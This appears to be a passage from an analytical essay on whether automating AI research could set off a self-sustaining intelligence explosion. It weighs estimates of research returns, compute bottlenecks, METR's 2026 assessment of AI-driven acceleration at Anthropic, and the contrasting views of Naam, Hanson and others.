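Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and better software doesn't add chips. Suppose research effort depends on labour and experiment compute, with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. If AI doubles the labour and experiment compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of only 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

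More generally, if effort rises by m% when efficiency rises by 1%, the condition for faster-than-exponential growth is r · m > 1. In the earlier calculation m was 1, but here it is 0.6, so r has to exceed 1.67. With an r of 1.5, each doubling now takes about 3.5% longer than the last, and ten doublings take nearly 12 years instead of five.

Experiments limit the speedup most if labour can't replace them at all. If half of a project's time goes into waiting for experiments, AI that does everything else instantly only doubles the speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside final training runs. They also cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute.

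Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the same obstacle and the months it can take to train each new model. It concludes that both would slow progress, but that plausible workarounds might still let AI software improve dramatically within months without additional computing power.

Some improvements may also need larger training runs before they help. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute and improvements raise A. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing unless T also increases.

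### Estimates for AI software

Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In the study that covered Stockfish, the median for computer vision was 1.4. Multiplying that by an m of 0.6 would give 0.84. Forethought concludes that in its model the returns are high enough for the loop to speed itself up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In the law of research progress, this means b is above 0, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't exclude an r above 1.

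Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and experiment compute. The result depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. Other estimates they list range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold for the whole process. With the same growth in staff and compute, r would be 0.8 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

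They then work out how much AI would have to add to research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Over that period, the productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported rose from roughly nothing to fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

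Other evidence on productivity is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. If output had exactly doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be 4.4% per point, and the loop would be less than a third as strong as it needs to be.

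The estimate of r matters as much as the gain from AI. If r were 2.1, 9% per point would already be enough. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), writing about the paper, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

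The blogger Zvi, who quotes the report at length, gives its main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Improving twice as fast means that time horizons double in about half the time.

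METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. AI mostly worked as an assistant to human researchers. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so it isn't confident about this.

Staff gave far higher numbers in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Even if effort really rose twelvefold, progress would be only about 2.7 times faster, using the chess exponent of about 0.4 for a.

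Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

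The comparison has weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration.

### Faster progress from a loop that can't sustain itself

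A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so a doubling doesn't show that an explosion has begun. Let q = r · m be the strength of the loop, with q = 1 as the threshold at which it sustains itself. If people keep increasing the other inputs at a steady rate, a loop below the threshold eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − q).

| Strength of the loop (q) | Long-run growth compared with no loop |
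|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's figures give a rough value of q if we assume that growing training compute supplied half of the old pace and still supplies the same amount. When the total pace doubled from 1 to 2, software's contribution rose from 0.5 to 1.5. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software's contribution would have been only 0.7 without it. AI therefore made software progress about 2.1 times as fast, which corresponds to a q of about 0.5. A total speedup of 1.3 gives a q of about 0.3, and a speedup of 3 gives about 0.6.

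All of these values are below 1, and the middle one is close to the value from Cunningham and colleagues. But the calculation assumes that the pace has settled. If the pace is still rising, the true q is higher and could be above 1.

### Naam's estimate

Naam was more sceptical in September 2026, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale above, that is a q of 0.1 to 0.2, which would speed up software progress by at most a quarter. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and superhuman AI in fields where computers can check the answers. He also expects AI to do research without people eventually, but thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

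Naam's case relies heavily on how little AI does alone. He cites OpenAI's internal task data and a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he also argues that running more agents in parallel mainly solves more problems at once, with gains on harder problems that shrink very quickly. If so, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run but not the useful research effort, and m is well below 1 even if experiments are cheap.

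### Why the estimates disagree

The disagreement is partly about timing and data. Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was speeding up. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. METR could also see three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. An earlier estimate from Anthropic, made without the newest of this data, was 1.7 instead of 1.9.

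Naam and METR also look at different things. An agent that fails to finish a four-hour task alone may still save a researcher three hours, so AI can speed up a company a great deal while completing almost nothing by itself. Naam's evidence about autonomy is therefore compatible with METR's doubled pace. His evidence is more relevant to what would happen if people stopped being the main source of ideas.

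"Due to AI" is also ambiguous, because it can mean better AI or more of it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A company that gets more research done by spending far more on AI labour is increasing an input, much as if it had hired more people, and that increase can't continue at the same rate. *Iron Makes Iron* reports a similar objection to METR's study, that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but more computing for AI researchers could still have had an effect.

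### Is AI research more like Go or more like the economy?

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's case for a much stronger loop in the future. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to superhuman within a few years once they could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. An automated researcher that works ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work each week. It could also build new practice environments for the next model. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares such environments to the games AlphaZero learned from.

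This applies Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero to AI research, and it depends on how much of that research can be scored cheaply and reliably. It is easy to check whether a change makes a model run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture works at full scale can require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help much more with some parts of the research than with others, and predict "growth spurts" that end when the other parts become the bottleneck. If training costs 100 and half of that is spent on a process that AI can improve, making the process 10 times cheaper cuts the total to 55, and making it 100 times cheaper cuts it only to 50.5.

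Hanson's position has changed little. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), he suggests that METR's result could reflect a one-time jump, optimisation for the benchmarks, or a shift of computing towards reinforcement learning. Even if the acceleration is real, he expects a foom in maths and coding to take decades to spread through the economy, because skill at those two wouldn't help a system learn most other jobs much faster. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, too, narrow skills can accelerate AI research without accelerating broader abilities or economic output.

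### Observations that would separate the views

The pace of software progress over the next year or two will help show how large q is. If q is about 0.5 and other inputs grow as before, progress should settle at about twice its old rate. If q is above 1, it should keep getting faster. Speed alone can still mislead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without passing it.

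Progress therefore has to be compared with inputs. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. If spending on AI labour levelled off and progress kept accelerating, rising inputs could not explain the acceleration. If progress slowed along with spending, Naam's view would be much more plausible.

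A company could measure the bottlenecks directly by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more experiment compute, then comparing their results. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra AI labour helped little without extra compute, m would be low, and even a high r might not sustain the loop.

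The useful evidence on Hanson's question comes from outside AI research. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he suggested tracking the automation of US jobs over time, among other things. A more direct test is whether models that have become much better at maths and coding also need much less training to learn an unfamiliar job, and Hanson expects that they won't.
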